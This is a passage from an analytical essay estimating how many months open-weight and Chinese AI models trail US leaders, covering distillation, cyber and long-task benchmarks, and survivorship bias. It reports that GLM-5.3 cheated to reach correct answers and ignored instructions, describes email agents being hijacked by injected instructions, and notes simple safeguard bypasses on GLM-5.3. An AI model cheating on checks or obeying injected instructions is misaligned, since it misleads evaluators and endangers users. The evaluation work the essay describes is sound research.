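months saved = 12 × ln(saving) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

According to Interconnects, Moonshot reported that changes in design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If Moonshot also doubled its computing power in that year, which is only a guess, its effective compute grew fivefold. At that rate, a threefold saving would equal 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 8.2 months of growth, a twofold saving 5.2 months, and a 1.5-fold saving three months.

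Eight months is probably too high for the strongest followers of 2026, because Epoch's clearest examples are student models that are smaller than their teachers and trained mainly by imitation. Imitation can save only part of the work for a follower building a very large model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### What the companies collected

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It used IP addresses, payment patterns and other account data to link the traffic to the companies. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to particular researchers. The last column below is based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

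| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |

Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot collections were large enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, the examples used for the imitation stage of Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, and some of the exchanges were for grading or for avoiding censored topics.

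These figures cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected on its own models, but they don't closely match how far each company caught up. MiniMax collected almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier that summer. Lambert's July ranking of the eight strongest developers put Moonshot third and left MiniMax out. If the leader's outputs were the main reason companies caught up, the company that collected the most should have done better.

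The White House went further than Anthropic in an April 2026 memorandum, accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum also stated that the resulting models match the originals only on selected benchmarks.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens their development times. They also say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

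Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, including three (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) that came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but it can't have used them to build the original R1. The list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek was trying to match with R1, even though OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning.

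China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations of theft and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official familiar with the talks, they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. It found that distillation is widespread, but many of the projects were small. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed Washington's view that distillation is the main reason for the developers' progress.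 They called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

Six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The September advisory repeats the claim and calls the amount of Fable data significant.

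Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because it came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Collecting the data needn't have taken long. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Moonshot would then have had to filter the answers, train on them and do the reinforcement learning that followed. It could have added some Fable data late in the process, which would fit both the government's claim and a small effect.

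However, the argument about timing applies only to Fable. The advisory lists 17 other models or model versions that Moonshot distilled, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both nearly a year old when K3 came out. Anthropic had also counted Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable existed. So K3 could have learned a lot from US models without learning anything from Fable.

Lambert has broader reasons for thinking that distillation contributed little. A model's final performance now depends more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Researchers building open training sets have struggled to train better students by replacing QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small reasoning model from Alibaba, with stronger teachers. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, any company could match K3 by training on K3's outputs,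 and they don't expect imitation alone to achieve that.

Lambert thinks distillation helps when a leader opens up a new subject. A follower with no good examples of its own can get its first ones from the leader, then improve through its own training. He estimates that this gains the follower a few months in that subject. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes the leader's outputs as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but not as the main source of Chinese companies' progress.

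Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic loses business to cheaper rivals and argues that distillation makes US export controls look less effective than they are. Lambert builds and promotes open models and opposes new restrictions on distillation. But Lambert's technical argument doesn't depend on secret evidence, and the poor match between the amounts collected and the results supports it. Distillation seems most likely to have saved K3 one to three months across all subjects, though it could have saved several more if Epoch's guess holds for models of K3's size. Adding one to three months to scaling01's interval of 4.4 to 6.1 months between US and Chinese models would give roughly five to nine months.

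### Can distillation explain the shrinking?

The open-weight lag fell most steeply between GPT-4, which open-weight models took about 16 months to surpass, and o1-preview, which they matched in about four. Distillation by Chinese companies can't explain how the first interval ended, because the model that surpassed GPT-4 was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so distillation could have helped shorten the second interval if DeepSeek did obtain o1's reasoning.

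After that, the campaigns grew, but the lag on Epoch's index stayed about the same. If distillation were powerful and spreading, we would expect the lag to have kept falling, unless something else, perhaps the growing cost of frontier training, was holding followers back. Lambert has a simpler explanation, which is that each collected answer now contributes less because imitation is a smaller part of training.

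If Lambert is right, distillation shortened the intervals of early 2025 more than those of 2026, so the time followers would have needed on their own has fallen more than the measured intervals suggest. If the agencies are right that distillation has become the core of Chinese development, it shortened the 2026 intervals more, and followers' own progress has been slower than it looks.

### If the leader blocks access

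In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies got in through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closes an account, another replaces it. The US agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when one is blocked, and others that check whether the answers have been tampered with.

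Better defences could still make distillation slower and more expensive. The agencies advise US companies to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation, which would make the collected data less useful. Companies also coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University. Kratsios argues that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

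Even if a block worked completely, the follower would keep its current models and all the answers it had already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is much of the attraction, since one expensive question can stay useful. The follower could also turn to open-weight teachers, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. The advisory's list for Moonshot already includes one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. US developers rely on open models too, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several that have built products on Chinese ones.

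The interval would therefore grow gradually, as the old answers became less useful. How much it would grow depends on what distillation does for the follower. If distillation saves a constant share of the computing, losing it delays the follower only once. With the fivefold yearly growth assumed above, a follower that lost a 1.5-fold saving would fall three months further behind and then stay at that distance. But if the follower needs the leader's examples to get started in each new subject, it is delayed again every time the leader moves into a new one.

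*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's, predicts that a block on distillation would set the labs back only temporarily. The setback would be worst for independent companies such as Moonshot, because large technology companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. No block has yet been tight enough to test this forecast.

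### If the leader keeps its best model private

A leader can also prevent distillation by not releasing its best model, or by giving only selected customers access to it. Followers then have to learn from weaker models, and to match the private model they must build one that is better than those they learned from.

A student model can surpass the teacher model whose outputs it trains on, but imitation alone is a poor way to do it. A student that predicts its teacher's text perfectly is only as good as its teacher. It can do somewhat better if its developer keeps only the answers that pass a check, since this filters out the teacher's mistakes. Any larger advantage has to come from the student's own training. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of Sonnet's lead to distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic could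 combine that distillation with its own data and repeated rounds of training.

Kimi K3 also beat its supposed teacher on at least one measure, topping a coding leaderboard run by Arena ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The Information. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, saw this as challenging the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from US ones.

The benefit to the leader of keeping a model private has a limit. Suppose a follower would need d months to match the model with the leader's outputs and n months without them. If the leader keeps the model private for w months, then

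catch-up interval = w + d or n, whichever is smaller

If the follower needs d = 5 months after release to catch up with distillation and n = 8 months to catch up without it, keeping the model private for two months makes the interval seven months, and keeping it private for three makes it eight. Waiting longer adds nothing, because the follower can catch up in eight months by its own work. The leader can therefore gain at most n − d, the three months that distillation would have saved the follower. It could gain more if privacy also hid the ideas behind the model or the fact that such a model was possible. While the model is private, the leader can also use it to train its next models.

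The release of OpenAI's o1 was close to a test of this question. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, which is the part most useful for distillation, yet DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview on Epoch's index after 4.3 months. If DeepSeek obtained the hidden reasoning, as OpenAI alleged, part of that speed came from the leader's outputs. If it did not, 4.3 months is roughly how long a strong follower needed when it had the idea and proof that it worked, but could not train on the leader's reasoning.

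## Does matching particular skills mean matching general ability?

A follower can match the leader on one kind of task months before it does so on another, so a single model can have several catch-up intervals. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good example. CAISI assessed it in July, and so did the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Their comparisons with closed US models give these intervals:

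| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Overall cybersecurity rating (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall rating, all subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| A simulated 32-step network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

GLM-5.2 also accepts only text, so on any test that uses pictures it has not caught up at all.

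Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. scaling01 found it ahead of every other model at designing web pages and level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips. On FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot published 35 benchmark scores for K3, including 24 for vision or agent tasks but none for cybersecurity, biology or very long documents.

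Some of this unevenness only reflects what each company chose to work on, but differences in general robustness reflect more than that. A model that does well on short, familiar tasks may still fail when the task is long or unfamiliar, or when someone is trying to mislead it. If followers are consistently weaker in these conditions, the usual benchmarks make the catch-up interval look too short.

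### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake ruins the whole task. Then

chance of finishing = rⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 30-step task 74% of the time, while one that is 97% reliable finishes it 40% of the time. The longest task a model can finish half the time has ln 0.5 ÷ ln r steps, where r is its reliability at each step. That is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 23 at 97%, so a difference of two percentage points triples the length of task the model can finish half the time.

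A short test can easily miss such a difference. On a test of 70 single-step tasks, two percentage points is one or two tasks, a gap that could easily be due to luck. A follower may therefore seem to have matched the leader even though it can finish only about half as many long tasks.

But compounding doesn't by itself lengthen the interval in months. If the leader was 97% reliable on each step six months ago, it already finished 40% of 30-step tasks then. A follower that reaches 97% today is six months behind on both short and long tasks. The interval is longer on long tasks only if they require something that short ones don't, such as keeping to a plan or recovering from mistakes. For example, a model that makes a mistake on 3% of steps, but notices and repairs half of those mistakes, is in effect 98.5% reliable and finishes 64% of 30-step tasks instead of 40%.

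### Seventy short tasks and one long one

AISI's study compares open-weight with closed models on both kinds of task. The 70 short tasks each test a specific skill and come in four levels of difficulty, from work a data analyst might manage to problems for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. The match is less certain at the top level, which has only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

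The long task is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cybersecurity even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this task.

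Since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, compounding alone would predict a match on the long one. Either the short tasks missed a small difference in reliability, or GLM-5.2 lacked something that only the long task required. The size of the difference in catch-up time is also uncertain. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 2.4 months apart, so matching the earlier model instead of the later one accounts for the whole difference between 4.3 and 6.7 months. A few more steps in the average run would have removed most of that difference.

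AISI regards its long-task results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a plan it could otherwise carry out. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

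The study also found that the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. The earlier figure comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives no separate 2025 figure for long tasks, and the two long-task lags in 2026, 6.7 months and at least 7 months, would both have been normal in 2025. The evidence that followers are catching up faster therefore comes mainly from the short tasks.

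In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark takes the longer lag on the simulated network as a sign that open-weight models sometimes lack "a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. A difference of one model version on a handful of networks supports such a general conclusion only weakly, but there is other evidence.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

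Kimi K3 came out in the same month as AISI's study and ranked much higher than GLM-5.2 on general tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had passed Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text answers. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after its launch. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven.

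If every step were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, these averages would mean that GLM-5.2 succeeded at each step about 92% of the time, Kimi K3 96% and the best US models 99.3%. Kimi K3 would then fail about six times as often per step as the best models. It would also finish 25% of its runs and the best models 80%, somewhat more than they actually did. Ten runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the shortfall would fit a chain in which a few steps are much harder than the rest, as would GLM-5.2's stall at step 11.

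The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20. Zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, which is far below the leaders' 49%. Partial credit made Kimi K3 look closer to the leaders than it would on a test that counted only the highest level.

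UK AISI and CAISI don't convert these results to months, but other results set some limits on how far behind Kimi K3 was. Mythos Preview, which launched 3.3 months before Kimi K3, scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, so Kimi K3 was at least 3.3 months behind on that benchmark. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had roughly matched Opus 4.5, so it was less than 7.7 months behind. Even the lower limit is more than twice the 1.2 to 1.6 months that scaling01 found for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

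The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model before its weights were public. They calculated its overall cybersecurity rating from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' ratings draw on several benchmarks. As in CAISI's earlier assessments, the US models ran without some of their safeguards.

### What GLM-5.3 changed in two months

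Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to KrASIA, a news site covering Asian technology, the two share the same base model, and Z.ai credits all the improvement to later training on longer and more realistic software work. Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company calls the model's cybersecurity skills "emergent", meaning they appeared without training aimed at them.

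GLM-5.3 matched the leader in finding flaws but not in using them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in software, it scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 was far ahead with 78.0%. A timed test suggests that Mythos 5 also made better use of extra time:

| Model | Tasks completed in two hours | In six hours | Increase |
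|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% |
| Mythos 5 | 181 | 247 | 36% |

Z.ai published these scores itself, and it acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at the early stages of security work than at complete operations.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own comparison. The developer Simon Willison quotes the main result, from 100 randomly chosen tasks in a private Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 4% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. If each model tried each task once, that is four successes against six, a difference that could easily be luck. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also tied on AISI's short tasks, so the benchmark is consistent with other tests on which models are close.

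Mythos Preview launched 4.2 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The ExploitBench scores suggest a similar interval, as Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI reported 57% for Mythos Preview. Even this hard, private test run by a rival gives an interval of little more than four months. But Anthropic wants to warn about open-weight models, so it could emphasise how close GLM-5.3 had come.

Epoch AI's October estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity is also based on GLM-5.3. The difference could come from the other tests in Epoch's index or from its later publication date. Mythos Preview was 4.2 months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and 6.3 months old when Epoch published, and no stronger open-weight model had appeared in between.

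Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) covers the same findings in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that breaks the rules to get the answer can match the leader's score without being as dependable.

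### Long tasks in software

METR has the best-known measure of how models handle longer tasks. It times skilled people on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to a model's chance of success. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. A follower that is capable but unreliable should look further behind at 80% than at 50%.

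In June 2025 METR tested several Chinese open-weight models and found that DeepSeek's latest were about level with the US frontier of late 2024. It also published the underlying estimates. For each DeepSeek model, the table gives the time since the first US model with at least as long a horizon:

| DeepSeek model | Interval at 50% | Interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
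| R1, January 2025 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| V3, March 2025 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Revised R1, May 2025 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

Two of the four catch-up intervals are longer at an 80% success rate than at 50%, one is the same and one is shorter. The revised R1 fits the idea that followers are less reliable, but its 80% horizon of just under four minutes has a confidence interval from about one minute to 11. At 50%, the closest of the stronger US models is o1, which also ranks just above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So in 2025 the strongest DeepSeek model looked no further behind on METR's tasks than on a general index.

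These horizons were about half an hour, so they are weak evidence of how models perform on work that takes days. The next Chinese model METR tested was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

Nobody can extend this series to the followers of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists updates through May 2026, but none adds a later Chinese model. METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warns that the best models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

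GLM-5.3's result on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering projects, suggests that long tasks are not always a weakness. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second, behind Fable 5, which was 2.2 months older. GLM-5.2 came fifth. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on simulated projects meant to resemble several days of an engineer's work, so its result may be due as much to the subject, software engineering, as to an ability to handle long tasks.

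### Furniture from photographs

Unfamiliar tasks are hard to find because developers start preparing for any test that becomes popular. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes an unfamiliar task that its staff made from a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out and labelled the pieces at a team meeting, then gave AI models the instruction manual and asked in which step each piece first appeared.

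The later version of the test uses 60 photos from three pieces of furniture. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones, compared with its general average of four months from the spring. The best score rose by an average of about five percentage points a month, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 points.

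The test is small, and it measures vision more than the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Z.ai's and Tencent's strongest open-weight models of that summer accepted only text, so fewer followers could attempt it. A long lag here is a real gap in what these companies' models can do, but it isn't a sign that the models generalise poorly, because the companies chose to leave vision out and could add it by training on images. Open-weight models also lag badly on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is better evidence that they struggle with new kinds of problem.

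### Agents under attack

An AI agent that reads someone's email may come across a message written to hijack it, for example with hidden instructions to send files to a stranger. In July 2026, CAISI tested for this weakness using simulated emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models. GLM-5.2 had looked fully secure against the public attacks, much as a follower can appear to have caught up on a public benchmark.

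This result is hard to turn into an interval. CAISI's security tests covered US models as old as Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 may have been more than four months behind. But CAISI doesn't report when US models first reached GLM-5.2's level. The adaptive test used only one type of attack with one goal. CAISI also ran the US models with their developers' protections switched on, so part of the difference may come from those protections rather than the models themselves.

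The difference is larger for safeguards against misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. Those methods never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor, and the results reflect the companies' priorities as much as their ability. A company that publishes its model's weights knows that users can remove the safeguards, so it has less reason to spend months perfecting them.

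### A day's work in finance or healthcare

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks come closest to testing paid work. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, gives agents long assignments in finance, healthcare and tax, with realistic files and requests that don't spell out every step. It also runs a ranking called Antidote, in which professionals such as doctors and lawyers judge answers to everyday questions. The same company therefore has results for many of the same models on short answers and on long jobs:

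| Model | Everyday answers (rating) | Finance jobs | Healthcare jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,099 | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,077 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,067 | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,055 | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,027 | 11.8% | 4.4% |

Kimi K3 is close to Fable 5 and ahead of Opus 5 on everyday answers, but it completes fewer than a third as many finance jobs as Fable 5 and fewer than a quarter as many as Opus 5. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading US model from the same summer, does no better than GLM-5.3 on healthcare and barely better on finance. The table shows that a model's short answers are a poor predictor of how well it does long jobs, but it doesn't show that this is true only of followers' models.

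When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on October 23, it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. But on Surge AI's finance jobs it scores 17.0%, against 37.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5, released 4.5 months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, had already scored slightly higher, so the catch-up interval on these jobs is at least 4.5 months. It could be longer, because Surge AI lists few results for models released before June.

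The same pattern appears in Surge AI's coding test, which requires the judgement of a very senior engineer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 16.7% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, both closed US models, each score 16.1%. The large gap on this test separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else, so neither Chinese origin nor open weights can explain it.

Surge AI's way of scoring the jobs turns small differences in quality into large differences in score, as in the 30-step calculation. On the tax assignments, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best model passes 10.8% of the time and Kimi K3 never does, but a model that consistently met 90% of the criteria would also get zero. The rule still makes sense for tax returns, which are of little use if one figure in ten is wrong.

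### How much of the difference comes from the testing?

Evaluators usually know the leading models better than the followers. In 2025, METR spent only about one working day per model finding the best set-up for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, less than for some earlier models. METR said that better agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, might have improved their results a lot. Agent software matters most on long tasks, where a small fault can recur at every step. GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. If Claude Code helps followers too, some of their weakness on other long tests may come from the tools evaluators gave them.

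Price also matters, because a user with a fixed budget could run a cheaper model several times. In AISI's tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's older data to argue that two runs of an open Chinese model achieve about as much as one run of the best Western model, for less money. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs (1 − 0.7²).

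Retrying works only if someone can tell which run succeeded, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a financial analysis. It also doesn't help with tasks the model can never do. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always succeeded at another third, so retrying helps only with the remaining third.

The strongest argument against a lasting difference is how quickly followers have broadened their skills. In April, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that models trained partly on a leader's outputs were no longer always inferior to the original, and gave GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example. In June, Lambert (2026) described GLM-5.2 as crossing a threshold for agent work in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Two months later, GLM-5.3 more than doubled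 GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without a new base model. A follower that can add a missing skill with two more months of training is not fundamentally narrow. But the leader has also improved, and the best score among the models tested on the same benchmark rose from 57% for Mythos Preview to 78% for Mythos 5.

For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval on AISI's long task is about two months longer than on its short ones. The difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro on finance jobs may be larger, while METR's 2025 data and FrontierSWE show no clear difference. A reasonable estimate is that short tasks understate the interval for long ones by zero to three months. This can't simply be added to the three-month correction for held-out tests, because much of the evidence for that correction comes from PortBench, which is itself a long task. The two estimates therefore partly measure the same weakness.

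## How does counting only matched results shorten the average?

A result that no follower has matched has no catch-up interval yet, so averages usually leave it out. The results that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing, which makes the average too short. This is a form of survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that made it through a filter.

The bias can also make intervals appear to shrink when their actual length hasn't changed. A result from six months ago can add a four-month interval to the list, but not a ten-month one.

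Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of the disease by April 5, 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on March 20 is in that group only if they died within about 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on March 31 only if they died within about five. The average time to death therefore looks shorter for people who fell ill later, even if the disease takes just as long to kill them.

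### A decline that isn't there

Suppose a leader's results fall into three groups, which are now 24, 12 and 6 months old. Each group has three results, and followers take 4, 10 and 20 months to match them. The true average is 11.3 months in every group, but an analyst looking at completed intervals today would see this:

| Age of the group | Matched so far, after | Still unmatched | Average observed |
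|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4, 10 and 20 months | None | 11.3 months |
| 12 months | 4 and 10 months | One result | 7 |
| 6 months | 4 months | Two results | 4 |

The averages fall by more than a third each time, which is not far from the halving that Cloutier and colleagues found across their three eras. All six completed intervals together average 8.7 months, which is 2.7 months too short.

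The error grows if leaders produce results increasingly often. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes this effect early in an outbreak, when a large share of patients fell ill recently and only the short stays among them have ended. Leading AI companies release models several times as often as they did in 2023, so recent results also make up a large share of any list of their results. If the newest group in the example had 12 results instead of three, with the same mix of intervals, the combined average would fall to 7.1 months.

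An analyst can avoid this false decline by sorting intervals by the date they ended, but that causes other errors. If the record begins in January 2023, no 20-month interval can end before September 2024. The early averages are therefore too low, and the series appears to rise. Growth in the number of results also still lowers the average, because the matches in any month come disproportionately from recent results. If that number doubles every year, the intervals in the example average about nine months when sorted by end date. This second error stays the same size while growth is steady, so it doesn't create a trend.

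### How much it matters for AI models

The bias affects only results recent enough that a slow follower might still be working on them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US ones by between four and 14 months. Suppose true intervals are spread evenly over that range, with an average of nine months, and that leaders produce results at a steady rate. The completed intervals then average 8.9 months for results between one and two years old, but 6.7 months for results from the past year, only about a quarter of which followers have matched. An analyst comparing the two years would see the average fall by more than two months even though the true intervals had not changed.

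Epoch's actual average was seven months, so long intervals are rarer than this calculation assumes and the real effect is probably smaller. Adding one or two months is a reasonable correction for a list mostly of the past year's results. Older results need little or no correction. This bias can't explain the large fall in catch-up time between GPT-4 and o1-preview, because followers matched both of them long ago.

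Counting only matched results limits what the three-era study could have found. Cloutier and colleagues published it on August 21, 2026, not quite nine months after Claude Opus 4.5 began their third era. If open-weight developers had again needed 17 months, the study would have had no third interval to report. The longest third interval it could have recorded was barely longer than the second era's 8.5 months. The interval it did record, 4.8 months, is well below that limit, so the bias doesn't account for it.

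Epoch AI's daily comparison is less affected by this problem because it also counts the days spent waiting for a stronger open-weight model. But it measures back to the most recent level that open-weight models have reached, so it can't show how long the leader's newest results will go unmatched.

### Keeping unmatched results in the count

A result that nobody has matched after 12 months still provides some information, because its interval must be longer than 12 months. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and medical researchers often deal with them because many patients are still alive when a study ends.

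Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. Applied to AI results, it estimates S(t), the share still unmatched t months after the leader achieved them:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, with one factor for each time up to t at which a match occurred

Here d is the number of results matched at that time. The number n counts the results that were still unmatched just before it and are old enough to have been observed for that long. A six-month-old result counts towards n at four months but not at ten. In the example, the calculation has three steps:

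| Months after the leader's result | Results still in the count (n) | Matched then (d) | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 × 6/9 = 2/3 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 × 2/4 = 1/3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 × 0 = 0 |

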